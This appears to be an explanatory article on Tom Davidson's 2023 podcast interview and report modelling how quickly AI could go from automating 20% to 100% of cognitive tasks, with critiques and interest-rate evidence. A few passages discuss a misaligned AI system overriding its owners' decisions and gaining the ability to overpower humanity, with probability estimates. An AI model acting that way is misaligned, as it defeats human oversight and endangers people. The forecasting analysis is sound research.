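# Tom Davidson on How Quickly AI Could Automate the Economy (Future of Life Institute Podcast, 2023)

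## The 2023 interview and the question it asks

The Future of Life Institute's *Tom Davidson on How Quickly AI Could Automate the Economy* (2023) is a podcast interview about how fast artificial intelligence could go from doing a modest share of the world's mental work to doing all of it. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the interview, which runs an hour and 56 minutes, on 8 September 2023. The host, Gus Docker, interviews Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. That June, Davidson had published a long report on the subject, in which his median estimate for this transition was about three years.

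The chapter list begins with the current pace of AI, its near-term risks, historical analogies, and the difference between benchmark scores and economic impact. At 18:30 Docker and Davidson turn to "takeoff", the researchers' word for the period of rapid change around human-level AI, and discuss it for about an hour. They start with bottlenecks and Davidson's model, then cover how AI could automate AI research, how hardware might hold that back, and how much of the research AI was already doing. They then discuss the step from 20% to 100% automation, followed by "AI takeoff in 3 years", the episode's longest chapter at nearly 16 minutes. They go on to economic impacts, further bottlenecks and the market's view of a fast takeoff. The last half hour covers Davidson's view that AGI (artificial general intelligence) by 2060 is hard to avoid, progress without more computing power, several safety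 topics and finally board games.

The episode is titled "How Quickly AI Could Automate the Economy." 80,000 Hours' similarly titled *Tom Davidson on how quickly AI could transform the world* (2023) is a separate three-hour interview from May of that year.

Davidson has a master's degree in physics and philosophy from Oxford. He had taught science at a British comprehensive school and worked as a data scientist at an education start-up, according to the newsletter Future Matters, which also interviewed him in 2023. His earlier reports dealt with when AGI might arrive and whether AI could make economic growth explosive. The takeoff report circulated as a draft from January 2023, and the final version, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, came out on 27 June. In it, Davidson (2023) asks how many years would pass between the point where AI could readily automate a fifth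 of cognitive tasks and the point where it could readily automate them all. The research group Epoch AI coded the simulation that produces the answer, and its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where readers can enter their own assumptions.

### Biological Anchors and the gap it left

Davidson was extending a 2020 forecast by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. Biological Anchors, usually shortened to Bio Anchors, tried to estimate when AGI would arrive. Cotra started from the amount of computation it would take to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Nobody knew this number, so she took several guesses from biology, including one based on the computing capacity of a human brain and another based on all the calculations animal brains performed over evolution, and combined them in a weighted average. The median was about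 10³⁵ FLOP, a trillion times more than the roughly 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3, the leading language model of the day.

The forecast then depended on how fast the gap would close as chips got cheaper, companies spent more on their largest training runs, and better algorithms got more out of each operation. "Effective compute" is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. As an illustration, if effective compute grew tenfold every two and a half years, a gap of twelve factors of ten would take thirty years to cross, and AGI would arrive in 2050. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, calls this step simple division, which is fair as long as the growth rates hold steady. Cotra's own inputs gave a median of 2053.

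A date of that kind doesn't tell us what AI will be able to do in the years before it. If AGI arrives in 2053, the AI of 2050 might already be doing half the world's office work, or it might be a modest help with email, and Bio Anchors is compatible with either. It also extrapolated progress in hardware and algorithms as though the AI systems of the 2040s wouldn't help build their successors. Davidson told Future Matters that this was the main thing he changed. An AI that falls well short of AGI can still help design chips, write code for experiments, and generate many ideas for new algorithms and discard the worst, so progress speeds up before AGI exists. Davidson kept Cotra's assumptions about training requirements but added this feedback, larger training budgets and the possibility of running very many weaker systems at once. Together, these changes moved the median year from 2053 to 2043.

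### What the percentages measure

Davidson measures progress towards AGI by the percentage of cognitive tasks that AI can do. A cognitive task is any part of a job that the human brain does, or that someone could in principle do remotely. This includes nearly all office work and a good deal of manual work. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* gives the example of a plumber, whose cognitive tasks include looking at and listening to the problem, choosing a plan, and deciding from second to second what to do with their hands.

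Each task is weighted by how much people earned doing it in 2020. Someone on $50 an hour who spends ten hours a week on spreadsheets adds $500 a week to the weight of spreadsheet work. A task's share is the total of these amounts across all workers, divided by everything that all workers earn. The percentage measures tasks rather than jobs, although Alexander's review of the report, Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, describes AI as doing 20% of "jobs". An AI that took over a fifth of everyone's working day would meet Davidson's 20% mark without taking over anyone's whole job. Davidson admits that the percentage would be hard to measure in practice, and that the economy has no fixed list of tasks, since new ones keep appearing.

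AI can "readily" perform a task only if it would be profitable for organisations to do the engineering and rearrange their work so that AI can take it on, and if they could finish within a year if they made it a priority. Davidson suggested to Future Matters that ChatGPT might be able to create tens of trillions of dollars of value if the whole economy reorganised itself around it, but that this would take about two decades. Because that is longer than a year, his definition excludes this value from what ChatGPT could readily do.

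Performing a task is also different from automating it. An AI might be able to perform half of all cognitive tasks, but if the world has only enough chips to run one copy, it will replace hardly anyone. To automate a task, AI systems together must be able to do more of it than people did. If people write a billion emails a day, AI must be able to write more than a billion of similar usefulness. "20%-AI" and "100%-AI" mean AI that could readily automate those shares of cognitive tasks, with enough computing power to run all the copies. Davidson uses "AGI" to mean AI that can readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, either as one system or as many specialised ones. A laboratory could therefore have AGI some time before the world has 100%-AI.

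World GDP was about $100 trillion a year when Davidson wrote, and about half of it went to workers. A fifth of that $50 trillion is $10 trillion a year, roughly what 20%-AI could add to the world economy if organisations used it wherever it was profitable. One percent is $0.5 trillion. Davidson thinks the $10 trillion is a little high because many tasks have a physical component that AI would not take over. He also expects spending to shift away from the automated tasks as they become cheap (economists call this a Baumol effect), but this changes how income is divided without reducing the addition to total output.

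Estimates of the AI market in 2023 ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion a year, and Davidson inferred from them that AI could then readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. The inference is rough, because sales measure what customers have already bought, whereas "readily automate" refers to what they could put in place within a year. Davidson also notes that AI's contribution to GDP may exceed its market size. Still, the estimate would have to be badly wrong for the true 2023 figure to be close to 20%.

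Davidson calls his choice of 20% as the starting point "fairly arbitrary", but he had reasons for choosing a number near it. A threshold of 5% would be too low because one or two isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, might be enough to reach it. At 50%, AI might already be transforming the world, so much of the change he wanted to time would have happened before the starting point. He told Future Matters that he wanted a point where AI had achieved several big successes, had an unmistakable effect on the world and had made governments and large companies aware of its importance, but where the period of greatest danger had not yet begun. He also recognised that the threshold could fail to mark such a point if AI took twenty or thirty years to reach 20%, at about one percentage point a year, because this would be ordinary technological progress and could go unnoticed.

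### Capability and impact

The scale measures what AI could do, though the episode's title, which refers to automating the economy, can obscure this. Davidson distinguishes "capabilities takeoff", how quickly AI's abilities improve around the human level, from "impact takeoff", how quickly its actual effect on the world grows. The three-year estimate is for capabilities takeoff, so most people might still be doing their old jobs on the day 100%-AI arrived.

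AI's economic impact can arrive more slowly or more suddenly than its abilities develop. In one case in the *Takeoff speeds report*, abilities rise quickly, but regulation, safety concerns and other obstacles keep advanced AI out of most workplaces and fade only over decades. In another, rules or caution keep AI from having almost any economic effect until a system with aims of its own overrides its owners' decisions, and the impact comes all at once. Davidson thinks impact is probably more important than abilities, and harder to forecast because more things influence it. So his model is most reliable on abilities, which he considers probably less important. That is a reasonable choice for a forecaster, but predicting when wages or employment will change also requires an estimate of the delays.

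### Earlier ideas of takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used a much later starting point. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, takeoff runs from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. It is slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, expresses the reasoning as a fraction in which the rate of improvement equals the effort going into making the system smarter divided by how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected the effort to rise steeply after human level, first because success attracts money and then because the AI does most of the work on itself, and he concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, still calls Bostrom's definition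 the classic one but complains that both of its endpoints are hard to define.

Davidson objects that the definition measures only from AGI onward and so leaves out most of the important developments. He told Future Matters that by the time AI can do everything people can do, events will already be moving very fast, and the main period of existential risk may be over. In his account, the feedback that Bostrom placed after human level begins earlier, when AI does some fraction of AI research. He puts Bostrom's interval at less than a year, but he regards the period before AGI as the larger point of disagreement.

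The other reference point was *Takeoff speeds*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018). In the older debate, a "fast takeoff" meant a breakthrough inside a small group, with little warning. Christiano argued instead that acceleration would be continuous and spread across the world. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first, and that AGI would already transform the economy. His test for this "slow takeoff" is whether world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% today.

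Davidson turned the test into a series of ratios between successive doubling times. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2, then in 1, the factors are 3, 4 and 2. Christiano had guessed in 2017 that the factors would be about 2. Davidson labels 2 or less slow and 4 or more fast, and his own best guess was in between, with a couple of factors of 3 or 4 and later ones slightly under 2. Past growth provides some support for factors of this size. In the data he used, the four doublings of world output between 1100 and 1913 had factors between 2 and 3, and all those since had factors below 2. But he did not want GDP as his main measure, because the need for factories, machines and other physical capital can hold output down while AI's abilities grow quickly, and the economic signs may appear long after dangerous abilities do.

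Davidson accepts Christiano's view that AI progress will be continuous but disputes the word "slow". Progress without sudden jumps can still be very fast. If AI went from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in three years at an even pace, it would gain about half a percentage point a week, and no single week would look like a breakthrough. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which nobody would want to ski down even though any two points a millimetre apart are at nearly the same height.

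The old labels are also misleading because, for a given difficulty of building AGI, a more gradual takeoff brings AGI sooner. Useful but limited systems appear earlier and have longer to speed up the research. In a sudden takeoff, those systems contribute little and people do nearly all the work.

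## How Davidson's model gets from 20% to 100% automation in about three years

Davidson estimates the time by dividing the effective FLOP gap by how quickly the effective compute in the world's largest training run grows. The gap is the effective compute needed to train AGI divided by the amount needed for a weaker AI that can readily do a fifth of cognitive tasks. In the summary that Open Philanthropy published, Davidson's best guess is that AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as the weaker AI, a gap of four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If training runs grew by half an order of magnitude a year, they would cross the gap in eight years. Davidson's estimate is about three years mainly because AI would speed up the research along the way.

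### The effective FLOP gap

Nobody had trained either system, so Davidson estimated the gap indirectly. The difficulty of AGI limits how large the gap can be. His median guess for AGI was 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, ten times the Bio Anchors median, because he thought AGI would be harder to build than the "transformative AI" that Cotra was technically forecasting. He doubted that even 10²⁷ FLOP, about 300 times the largest published training run of 2022, would be enough for 20% of tasks. If so, the gap is less than nine orders of magnitude.

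Comparisons between brains suggest a much smaller gap. The human brain has roughly three times the computing capacity of a chimpanzee's, and Davidson allows another factor of three for better "software". If the difference between a chimp and a human is enough to go from automating 20% of tasks to automating all of them, the gap is only one or two orders of magnitude.

He gets a similar answer from studies of brain volume and IQ, which he reads as showing that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. Making a brain ten times larger takes about 24 increases of 10%, which would add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. An AI model ten times larger needs about 100 times more training compute, because it also needs more data, so the gap would be two orders of magnitude. Davidson admits that this is a heroic extrapolation. The studies measured ordinary differences between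 people, whose brain volumes typically vary by about 10%.

Both comparisons also treat intelligence as a single scale, but AI's abilities are very uneven. Davidson points out in the *Takeoff speeds report* that someone with an IQ of 45 can't multiply seven-digit numbers in their head, though a calculator can multiply them. AI might automate 20% of tasks through strengths like this and still be far from automating the rest.

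Davidson roughly estimated how much more training compute it would take to go from 20% to 100% automation, partly from language-model benchmarks. The researcher Lukas Finnveden had extrapolated the scores of OpenAI's GPT models, and his trends suggested that the easiest benchmark would reach 90% with four or five orders of magnitude less training compute than the hardest. Davidson cut this to three to allow for more efficient training methods, then added two because jobs vary more than language tests do. He also guessed, from using GPT-2 and GPT-3, that full automation would take two more improvements as large as the one between those models, which is also about five orders of magnitude.

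The gap could be even wider if the hardest tasks require training on problems that take months rather than seconds. But partly automating a job can be awkward. An AI that writes presentations from a carefully formatted plan is not much help if someone has to produce the plan. If companies can't automate much of a job until AI can do nearly all of it, the gap between 20%-AI and 100%-AI will be narrow.

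Davidson used his judgement to weigh all this and settled on four orders of magnitude, with anything from one to eight plausible. Four is a compromise between evidence for about two and evidence for about five, and none of this evidence measures economic tasks directly.

### How fast training runs grow

Effective compute has three components, which multiply together:

effective compute in the largest run = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

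When quantities multiply, their growth rates add:

g(effective compute) = g(software) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(training spend)

These are continuous growth rates, so 230% a year means a tenfold increase. If software and FLOP per dollar each grow at 40% and spending grows at 30%, the total is 110%, or about half an order of magnitude a year.

Davidson expected investment to accelerate once governments and large companies "wake up" to what AI could be worth, which in his best guess happens when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. His estimates for the period after that, as of 2023, were:

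| Component | Growth after "wake-up" | Source of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | 31% a year (doubling every 2.2 years) | Research spending grows 25% a year |
| FLOP per dollar | Doubling about every 3 years, then faster | Research spending grows 17% a year |
| Training spend | About 97% a year, later 22% | A larger share of the world's chips, later only more chips |

Training spend can grow so quickly at first because the largest runs of 2022 used a tiny share of the world's computing capacity. Davidson estimated that a developer could have used 1,000 to 10,000 times more without anyone making another chip, though he expected that margin to shrink to 10 to 100 times by 2030. Once one run uses about a tenth of world capacity, spending can grow only as fast as chip production. He based his 22% growth figure for this stage on the growth of the chipmaker TSMC, munitions output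 in the Second World War and the time it takes to build a chip factory. He calls these numbers "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

Altogether, effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first and about 0.4 later. If the gap is four orders of magnitude, using a larger share of the world's chips covers one. The other sources of growth cover the remaining three at 0.4 a year, which takes about eight years. A gap of two would take about three years, since the larger share of chips would cover half of it. By the same arithmetic, a gap of eight would take more than seventeen years.

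### Why research gets harder

Davidson takes his equation for research progress from semi-endogenous growth theory, a branch of economics in which new ideas become harder to find:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^φ

Here A is the level of technology (such as the efficiency of software), R is the amount of research at a given time, and δ is a constant. If λ is less than 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work, so a hundred people achieve less in one year than ten people achieve in ten. If φ is less than 1, technology grows more and more slowly unless R keeps rising.

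When λ is 1, the equation makes A proportional to cumulative research raised to the power r, where r = 1/(1 − φ). Each time cumulative research doubles, technology doubles r times. Davidson estimated that r was 5.2 for hardware, based on the history of graphics chips between 2006 and 2022.

For software, progress in image recognition suggested an r of about 2.5. Davidson halved this to 1.25, following Cotra, who expected slower progress on something nobody had built before than on a standard benchmark. With r at 1.25, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 1.7 times as much new research as the previous one. Davidson also makes r fall towards zero as technology approaches physical limits.

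### AI joins the research

In the Full Takeoff Model, Davidson's simulation, AI takes over more research tasks from people as training runs grow. Better software increases effective compute, which lets developers train AI that can do more research tasks and run more copies of it on the tasks it already does. The additional research improves software further. Better chips have the same effect after a delay, because factories have to make them. AI also increases GDP, which leaves more money for chips.

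Davidson's model ties the share of tasks AI can do to the amount of effective compute. In the best-guess case, AI can perform 20% of tasks at 10³² effective FLOP and 100% at 10³⁶, and each tenfold increase in compute adds more tasks than the last.

It also needs a rule for how much research gets done when AI does some tasks and people do the others. Davidson uses a CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"), a standard formula in economics for combining inputs that only partly replace each other. With two groups of tasks, it is:

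Y = [f · a^ρ + (1 − f) · h^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is total output, f is the share of tasks that AI does, a is the output on each of those tasks, and h is the output on each task that people do. The more negative the substitution parameter ρ is, the more the slow tasks hold back the rest. Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5.

Suppose AI does half of all research tasks, and output on every task starts at 1. If AI's output on each of its tasks rises to 10, total research rises to only 2.3 times its starting level. If AI's output rises to 100, research reaches 3.3 times that level. With unlimited AI, the first term disappears and Y = (0.5)^(−2) = 4, so research can't rise any further unless output on the human tasks does. But the people whose tasks AI took over can move to the other half and double the output there. Then h = 2, and with unlimited AI, research reaches 8 times its starting level.

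If AI is unlimited and people have moved to the tasks it doesn't do, the same formula gives about a 2-fold increase when AI does 20% of tasks and a 64-fold increase when it does 75%. Most of the acceleration therefore comes late. These increases are short-run, because faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner.

The full model has other bottlenecks. Hardware research needs equipment, and software research needs chips for experiments, which extra thinking can't replace. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no additional equipment would raise hardware research about a hundredfold and GDP only about sixfold.

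### From eight years to three

A simple calculation based on human investment alone gave an estimate of eight years. The Full Takeoff Model handles that investment in more detail, including the delay before new chip designs reach factories and the duplication of research effort, which raises the estimate to about 12 years. (A table in the full report gives 14.) Adding AI automation then reduces the estimate to about 5 years.

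A simple calculation shows why automation has such a large effect. Let x be the share of tasks that AI can't yet do, and suppose that progress is 1/x times as fast as it would be without AI. Going from x = 0.8 to x = 0 takes 0.8 units of time at a constant speed of 1. With the acceleration it takes 0.8²/2, or 0.32, which is 2.5 times as fast. Davidson's simulations give about the same ratio.

The five-year figure uses Davidson's best guess for every input. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch AI ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges he chose. The draws excluded combinations in which existing AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research. This ruled out many cases where AGI was easy to build but the gap was large, so the median gap fell from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude and the median takeoff fell to about 4 years.

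The estimate falls by a final year, to about three years, because AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. When AI can do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it might already be able to do 40% of those in AI research. Takeoff is longer when measured by research tasks alone, because AI reaches 20% of those tasks earlier.

Davidson also gave his own probabilities, adjusted for things the model leaves out:

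| Percentile | Simulation, whole economy | Davidson, whole economy | Simulation, AI research | Davidson, AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 years | 0.3 years | 1.6 years | 1 year |
| 50th | 2.9 years | 3 years | 4.3 years | 5 years |
| 90th | 12.5 years | 20 years | 14.6 years | 25 years |

The simulation's figures assume that full automation arrives by 2100. Davidson added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump. He also lengthened his takeoff estimates somewhat in general, to allow for slow deployment and for work such as gathering data. These changes nearly cancel at the median, which is about three years, but his 10th and 90th percentiles are under four months and twenty years.

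In the simulation, software efficiency also improves faster as 100%-AI approaches. Its median doubling time falls from 2.4 years, five years before 100%-AI, to about ten weeks, one year before.

### How difficulty affects speed and timing

Of all the inputs, the compute needed for AGI has the largest effect on takeoff speed, followed by the compute gap between 20% and 100% automation. Takeoff is faster if AGI needs less compute, partly because the gap can't be larger than the distance from existing AI to AGI. AI would also reach 20% automation sooner, when the largest training runs still used a small share of the world's chips and developers could quickly use more of them. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from about 10³⁶ to about 10³¹ FLOP, the median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7, and the median year for full automation moved from 2043 to 2034. The probability that world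 output doubles over four years before it doubles in one, which is Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, fell from 74% to 49%.

If the difficulty of AGI stays the same and only the gap changes, a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner. Suppose AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP. With a gap of two orders of magnitude, AI can do 20% of tasks only at 10³⁴ FLOP. With a gap of six, it can do them at 10³⁰, long before AGI, so it can speed up research over a much longer period.

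This early help is the main reason Davidson's median year is 2043 rather than the 2053 of Bio Anchors. In his best-guess case, it brings AGI forward by about six years, and faster growth in training budgets brings it forward by about two. Another reason is that developers can make up for a smaller training run by running AI for longer on each problem. OpenAI had found that generating 100 answers to a maths problem and picking the best improved results as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson estimates that by the time anyone could afford a training run of 10³⁶ FLOP, there would be enough computing power to run ten trillion AGIs, and some of it could make up for weaker models. The simulation still puts a tenth of the probability before 2030 and at least a tenth after 2100.

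### From AGI to superintelligence

Davidson expected less than a year between AGI and superintelligence, by which he means AI that greatly surpasses people at practically all cognitive tasks. One of his rough calculations starts with 20,000 good software researchers who double the efficiency of AI software in two years, or 40,000 years of work. He assumes that by the time AGI arrives, the next doubling will take a hundred times as much work, or four million years. But the chips used to train even an AGI that needed relatively little training compute (10³² FLOP over four months) could run a billion copies of it. If a tenth of them worked on software, they would do four million years of work in about two weeks, though Davidson puts it at about a month.

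Whether progress keeps accelerating after that depends on r. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling software efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers. When r is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty, and each doubling takes less time than the last. Davidson put the chance of such a software intelligence explosion, which he then called a "software-only singularity", at about 65%, and expected it to end as returns worsened. He told 80,000 Hours that, unless people deliberately slowed down, a conservative default was a thousandfold improvement in the first year after AI could do all the work of leading labs. That is about ten doublings, or one every five weeks.

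He listed several ways this could fail. Software research might have become much harder by then, or the AIs might have to wait for expensive experiments and training runs that take months. If AGI needed less than 10²⁸ FLOP, there might not be enough chips to run many copies. Even so, he thought a year would probably be enough.

### What the model leaves out

Davidson assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to build AGI with 2020 methods, and that better algorithms only reduce this amount. If AGI needs a fundamentally new approach, the calculation could be far too optimistic. He also leaves out data and training environments, which could slow takeoff if they take a long time to produce or speed it up if they don't. Progress is smooth in the model, so a sudden jump could make takeoff faster than in any of the model's runs. He put the probability of a jump worth more than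 ten years of earlier progress at about 6%.

The model assumes that companies start using AI as soon as it is good enough, and that workers move to other tasks as soon as AI takes over theirs. Both assumptions make AGI arrive too early, though Davidson expected shorter delays in AI research than in businesses that deal with the public. He also sets the growth of investment by hand, without modelling what companies would gain from it. The model can be used to estimate when AI could readily add $10 trillion a year to GDP, but not when AI could deceive or overpower people.

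## Bottlenecks, economic effects and safety in the 2023 debate

Davidson's median estimate was a three-year takeoff, but in the January 2023 post that introduced his draft report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he put the chance of a takeoff longer than five years at about 40%. AI might be much better at some tasks than others, so that it could do 20% of them long before it could do them all. Progress might also slow after the 20% mark because developers can't keep using a larger share of the world's chips forever, new researchers take years to train, and companies or governments might slow down on purpose.

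### Uneven abilities

AI is easier to train for tasks that take seconds rather than months, that come with plenty of examples, and whose answers are easier to check than to produce. People will also trust it sooner where mistakes do little harm. Many jobs have few of these features. Davidson told Future Matters that this variation among tasks was the main argument for a large gap between 20% and 100% automation.

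Davidson suggests that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive work of 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that did not bring them close to automating the rest. AI might likewise automate a fifth of the tasks of 2020 by fairly narrow means.

Trent Kannegieter gave a more specific version of this objection in *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)*, which offers five arguments for longer timelines. One is that 2020-style models can't reliably infer a general rule from a few examples and apply it somewhere new, however much computing power they get. On visual puzzles designed to test this, people scored 91% and GPT-4 scored 33%. Kannegieter concluded that companies would keep people in charge of safety-critical work until someone made a further breakthrough.

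Later models far surpassed the scores of 2023, so those scores are weak evidence of the limits of AI. The point about reliability is stronger, because a system that is right 99% of the time may still need human supervision. Davidson replied that the ability to generalise might come with scale, since a model that understands causes will be better at predicting text it hasn't seen. But he agreed that full automation might need new algorithms, perhaps for memory, and that this could delay it significantly.

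Kannegieter also expected training data to get worse as AI-generated text filled the internet and as publishers, unions and copyright holders withdrew their work. Davidson thought that text generated specifically for training might be better than random web pages. Kannegieter answered that such text would have to reflect the real world accurately and include rare cases in realistic proportions. Davidson's model has no variable for data, so it can't be used to resolve this disagreement.

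That omission weakens another of Davidson's conclusions. He found it hard to get the model to produce a takeoff longer than ten years unless AGI needed at least 10³⁸ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. But if automating the last tasks requires data that nobody has collected, takeoff could be long even if AGI needs much less compute.

### The last tasks

Economists often object that if AI can do only 90% of tasks, the remaining 10% will limit its effect. Davidson used to give this objection more weight. By 2023 he thought that automating 90% of cognitive tasks would speed up AI research and attract so much investment that the rest would soon follow.

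The CES formula in Davidson's model shows how large the speed-up could be. Suppose AI can do unlimited work on 90% of research tasks, and all the researchers move to the remaining 10%. With his substitution parameter of −0.5, research output rises a thousandfold in the short run. With a parameter of −2, which makes the remaining tasks a much tighter bottleneck, it rises about 32-fold. Even if extra work on one task can't make up at all for a shortage on another, output rises tenfold, because each remaining task has ten times as many people on it.

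This only works if people can do the remaining tasks. If the last tenth consists of waiting for experiments to finish, moving researchers to it achieves nothing. Davidson told Future Matters that he most wanted to know how much progress in algorithms came from thinking and how much from brute experimentation. Progress could become extremely fast near full automation if it comes mostly from thinking, but AI can't speed it up nearly as much if it comes mostly from experiments, because automating the researchers doesn't immediately provide more chips.

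Davidson gave 80,000 Hours a partial answer for science in general. He said that a billion AI researchers with too few experiments to run would plan each one in minute detail, analyse the results from every angle, and direct people to keep the laboratories running all night. These gains are real, but some can happen only once. For example, a laboratory that goes from eight hours a day to twenty-four triples its running time but cannot extend it further.

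In his review of Davidson's report, Scott Alexander compared the problem of bottlenecks to taking the plans for a stealth bomber to ancient Rome. Even if the Romans were willing to help, they would need centuries to build up the coal, oil, steel, aluminium and microchip industries first. Someone who expects a fast takeoff will reply that a superintelligence would find a shorter route, and neither side can prove its case. Alexander liked that Davidson had turned this old argument into a number that readers could change for themselves.

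When he tried the online model, the acceleration disappeared if he made the bottlenecks or the duplication of research severe enough, but he thought the values required didn't match real economies. The website's "conservative" settings also removed the acceleration, and he couldn't tell which setting was responsible. He added that a workforce of a hundred million AI workers would be so unusual that past economies might be a poor guide.

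Alexander was more suspicious of Davidson's dates than of his three-year takeoff. He thought forecasters tended to adjust their inputs until the answer matched prevailing opinion. Davidson's date of 2043 was close to that opinion, but there was no prevailing opinion for the takeoff estimate to match. If anything, Alexander thought AGI would come earlier, since Davidson's guess that investors would "wake up" around 2034 already looked too late.

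Davidson may also have underestimated how much researchers duplicate one another's work. His research equation accounts for this duplication with an exponent, λ, which he set at 0.7, so ten times as many researchers produce about five times as much. Kannegieter cited estimates for machine learning of between 0.02 and 0.13. At 0.1, ten times as many researchers produce about 1.26 times as much, and full automation moves from 2040 to 2045 with the website's best-guess settings. A reader who tried other settings got a delay of two or three years.

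Davidson accepted that his figure might be too high, but he expected the penalty to be smaller for AI than for people. A field that grows quickly has to hire less able researchers, whereas every copy of an AI is as good as the original. Developers could also run fewer copies at a higher speed. One researcher who thinks ten times as fast doesn't duplicate anyone's work, so this would be a very large advantage if the penalty were severe.

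Chips are a more physical constraint, and Davidson acknowledged that their complicated supply chain would make production hard to expand quickly. Kannegieter noted that the Taiwanese company TSMC made around 90% of the most advanced chips, and estimated that a Chinese invasion would set AI back by about 20 months while other firms caught up. The Metaculus forecast at the time was a 40% chance of a full-scale invasion by 2035, which makes the expected delay about eight months. That is short compared with Davidson's range for takeoff, but an invasion midway through a three-year takeoff could more than double the time left.

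### Deployment and growth

Davidson expected that if AI was aligned, meaning that it tried to do what people wanted, its use would take about ten years to grow from 20% of tasks to more than 95%, while its abilities would take about three. New technologies usually take decades to affect growth noticeably. Workers and companies that stood to lose from AI would try to block it, and people would be slow to hand over important decisions even to a system with a good safety record.

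He wasn't confident about this order. A leading company might keep its best AI for its own research, then release a superhuman system all at once. Such a system might also persuade regulators, with good arguments, to allow its use. He expected the use of AI in AI research to keep up with its abilities, because the companies would face little regulation and could put new systems to work immediately.

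Davidson expected the impact of misaligned AI to grow faster than its abilities, because the impact could jump when the systems took control. He thought AI would probably have a large economic effect before it could overpower humanity. He put the chance that it would gain this ability while adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy at about 15%. That amount corresponds to about 6% of cognitive tasks, and he expected AI to be able to do at least 60%, and probably more than 85%, before it could overpower humanity.

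Davidson told 80,000 Hours that aligned AGI would eventually, by default, lead to growth about ten times as fast as in the past century, so that fifty years of technological change would fit into five. Tens of millions of people work in research and development, while AGI could supply the equivalent of billions. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asked whether ideas would become too hard to find. Davidson agreed that they were getting harder to find, since the scientific workforce had grown by 4% or 5% a year for eighty years while technological progress had, if anything, slowed. But he argued that AIs doing research could design better chips, algorithms and robots, so their own numbers would grow fast enough to compensate.

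Kannegieter thought the economic gains from automation would be smaller than Davidson assumed. In one example, a bank employs a trader who earns $100,000 and brings in $150,000. Replacing the trader with a program that brings in $140,000 and requires no salary would increase the bank's profit by $90,000, but the trading desk would produce $10,000 less. The economy gains only if the trader finds other useful work, and many people in that position might not.

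Davidson agreed that his assumptions about GDP were too aggressive, but he thought they made little difference to takeoff. The share of GDP that people invest in AI matters more in his model. They might invest heavily because of what AI could do later, even if it had added little to output so far. If they waited for results before they invested, slow growth would delay AI too.

### What interest rates implied

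If such rapid growth was coming, investors should have been acting on it. In January 2023 the economist Basil Halperin, with Trevor Chow and Zach Mazlish, used long-term real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) to argue that financial markets weren't expecting AI to transform the world within about thirty years. In *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, a later episode of the same podcast, Halperin explains that people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon, and even less if they expect to be dead. Either expectation reduces savings, so borrowers compete for less money and real interest rates rise.

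A standard equation in economics describes the relationship:

r = d + x + θ · g

Here r is the real interest rate, d is how impatient people are, x is the yearly chance of extinction, and g is the growth of consumption. θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If d is 1%, x is zero and θ is 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%. If everyone expected twenty more years of 2% growth followed by ten years of 30% growth, the thirty-year rate would be about 12%.

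Halperin prefers interest rates to share prices because good and bad outcomes would push rates in the same direction. Share prices are harder to interpret because a boom would raise the value of many companies, while extinction would wipe it out. Real rates were negative in 2020 and 2021. They rose over the following years, but Halperin thinks the rise was probably due to central banks fighting inflation.

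The argument is strongest against the view that investors were nearly certain of a boom. In the same example, if they gave the boom a 50% chance, the thirty-year rate would be about 5%. If they gave it a 10% chance, the rate would be about 3.3%, hardly different from the rate with no boom. So low rates were compatible with investors taking the possibility of fast AI progress seriously, but not with them sharing Davidson's median of 2043 and also expecting a boom soon after.

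Investors could also have been wrong. Halperin says that few people in finance were thinking about the question in early 2023, and that markets are worse at correcting mistakes that take a long time to pay off. Four years before an American presidential election, a hopeless candidate can keep surprisingly good odds in a prediction market, because betting against them ties up money until the election. But he points out that share prices already depend on profits ten or twenty years away, so investors have to think that far ahead. He considers market prices a good starting point for most people, including those who believe they know better about one thing.

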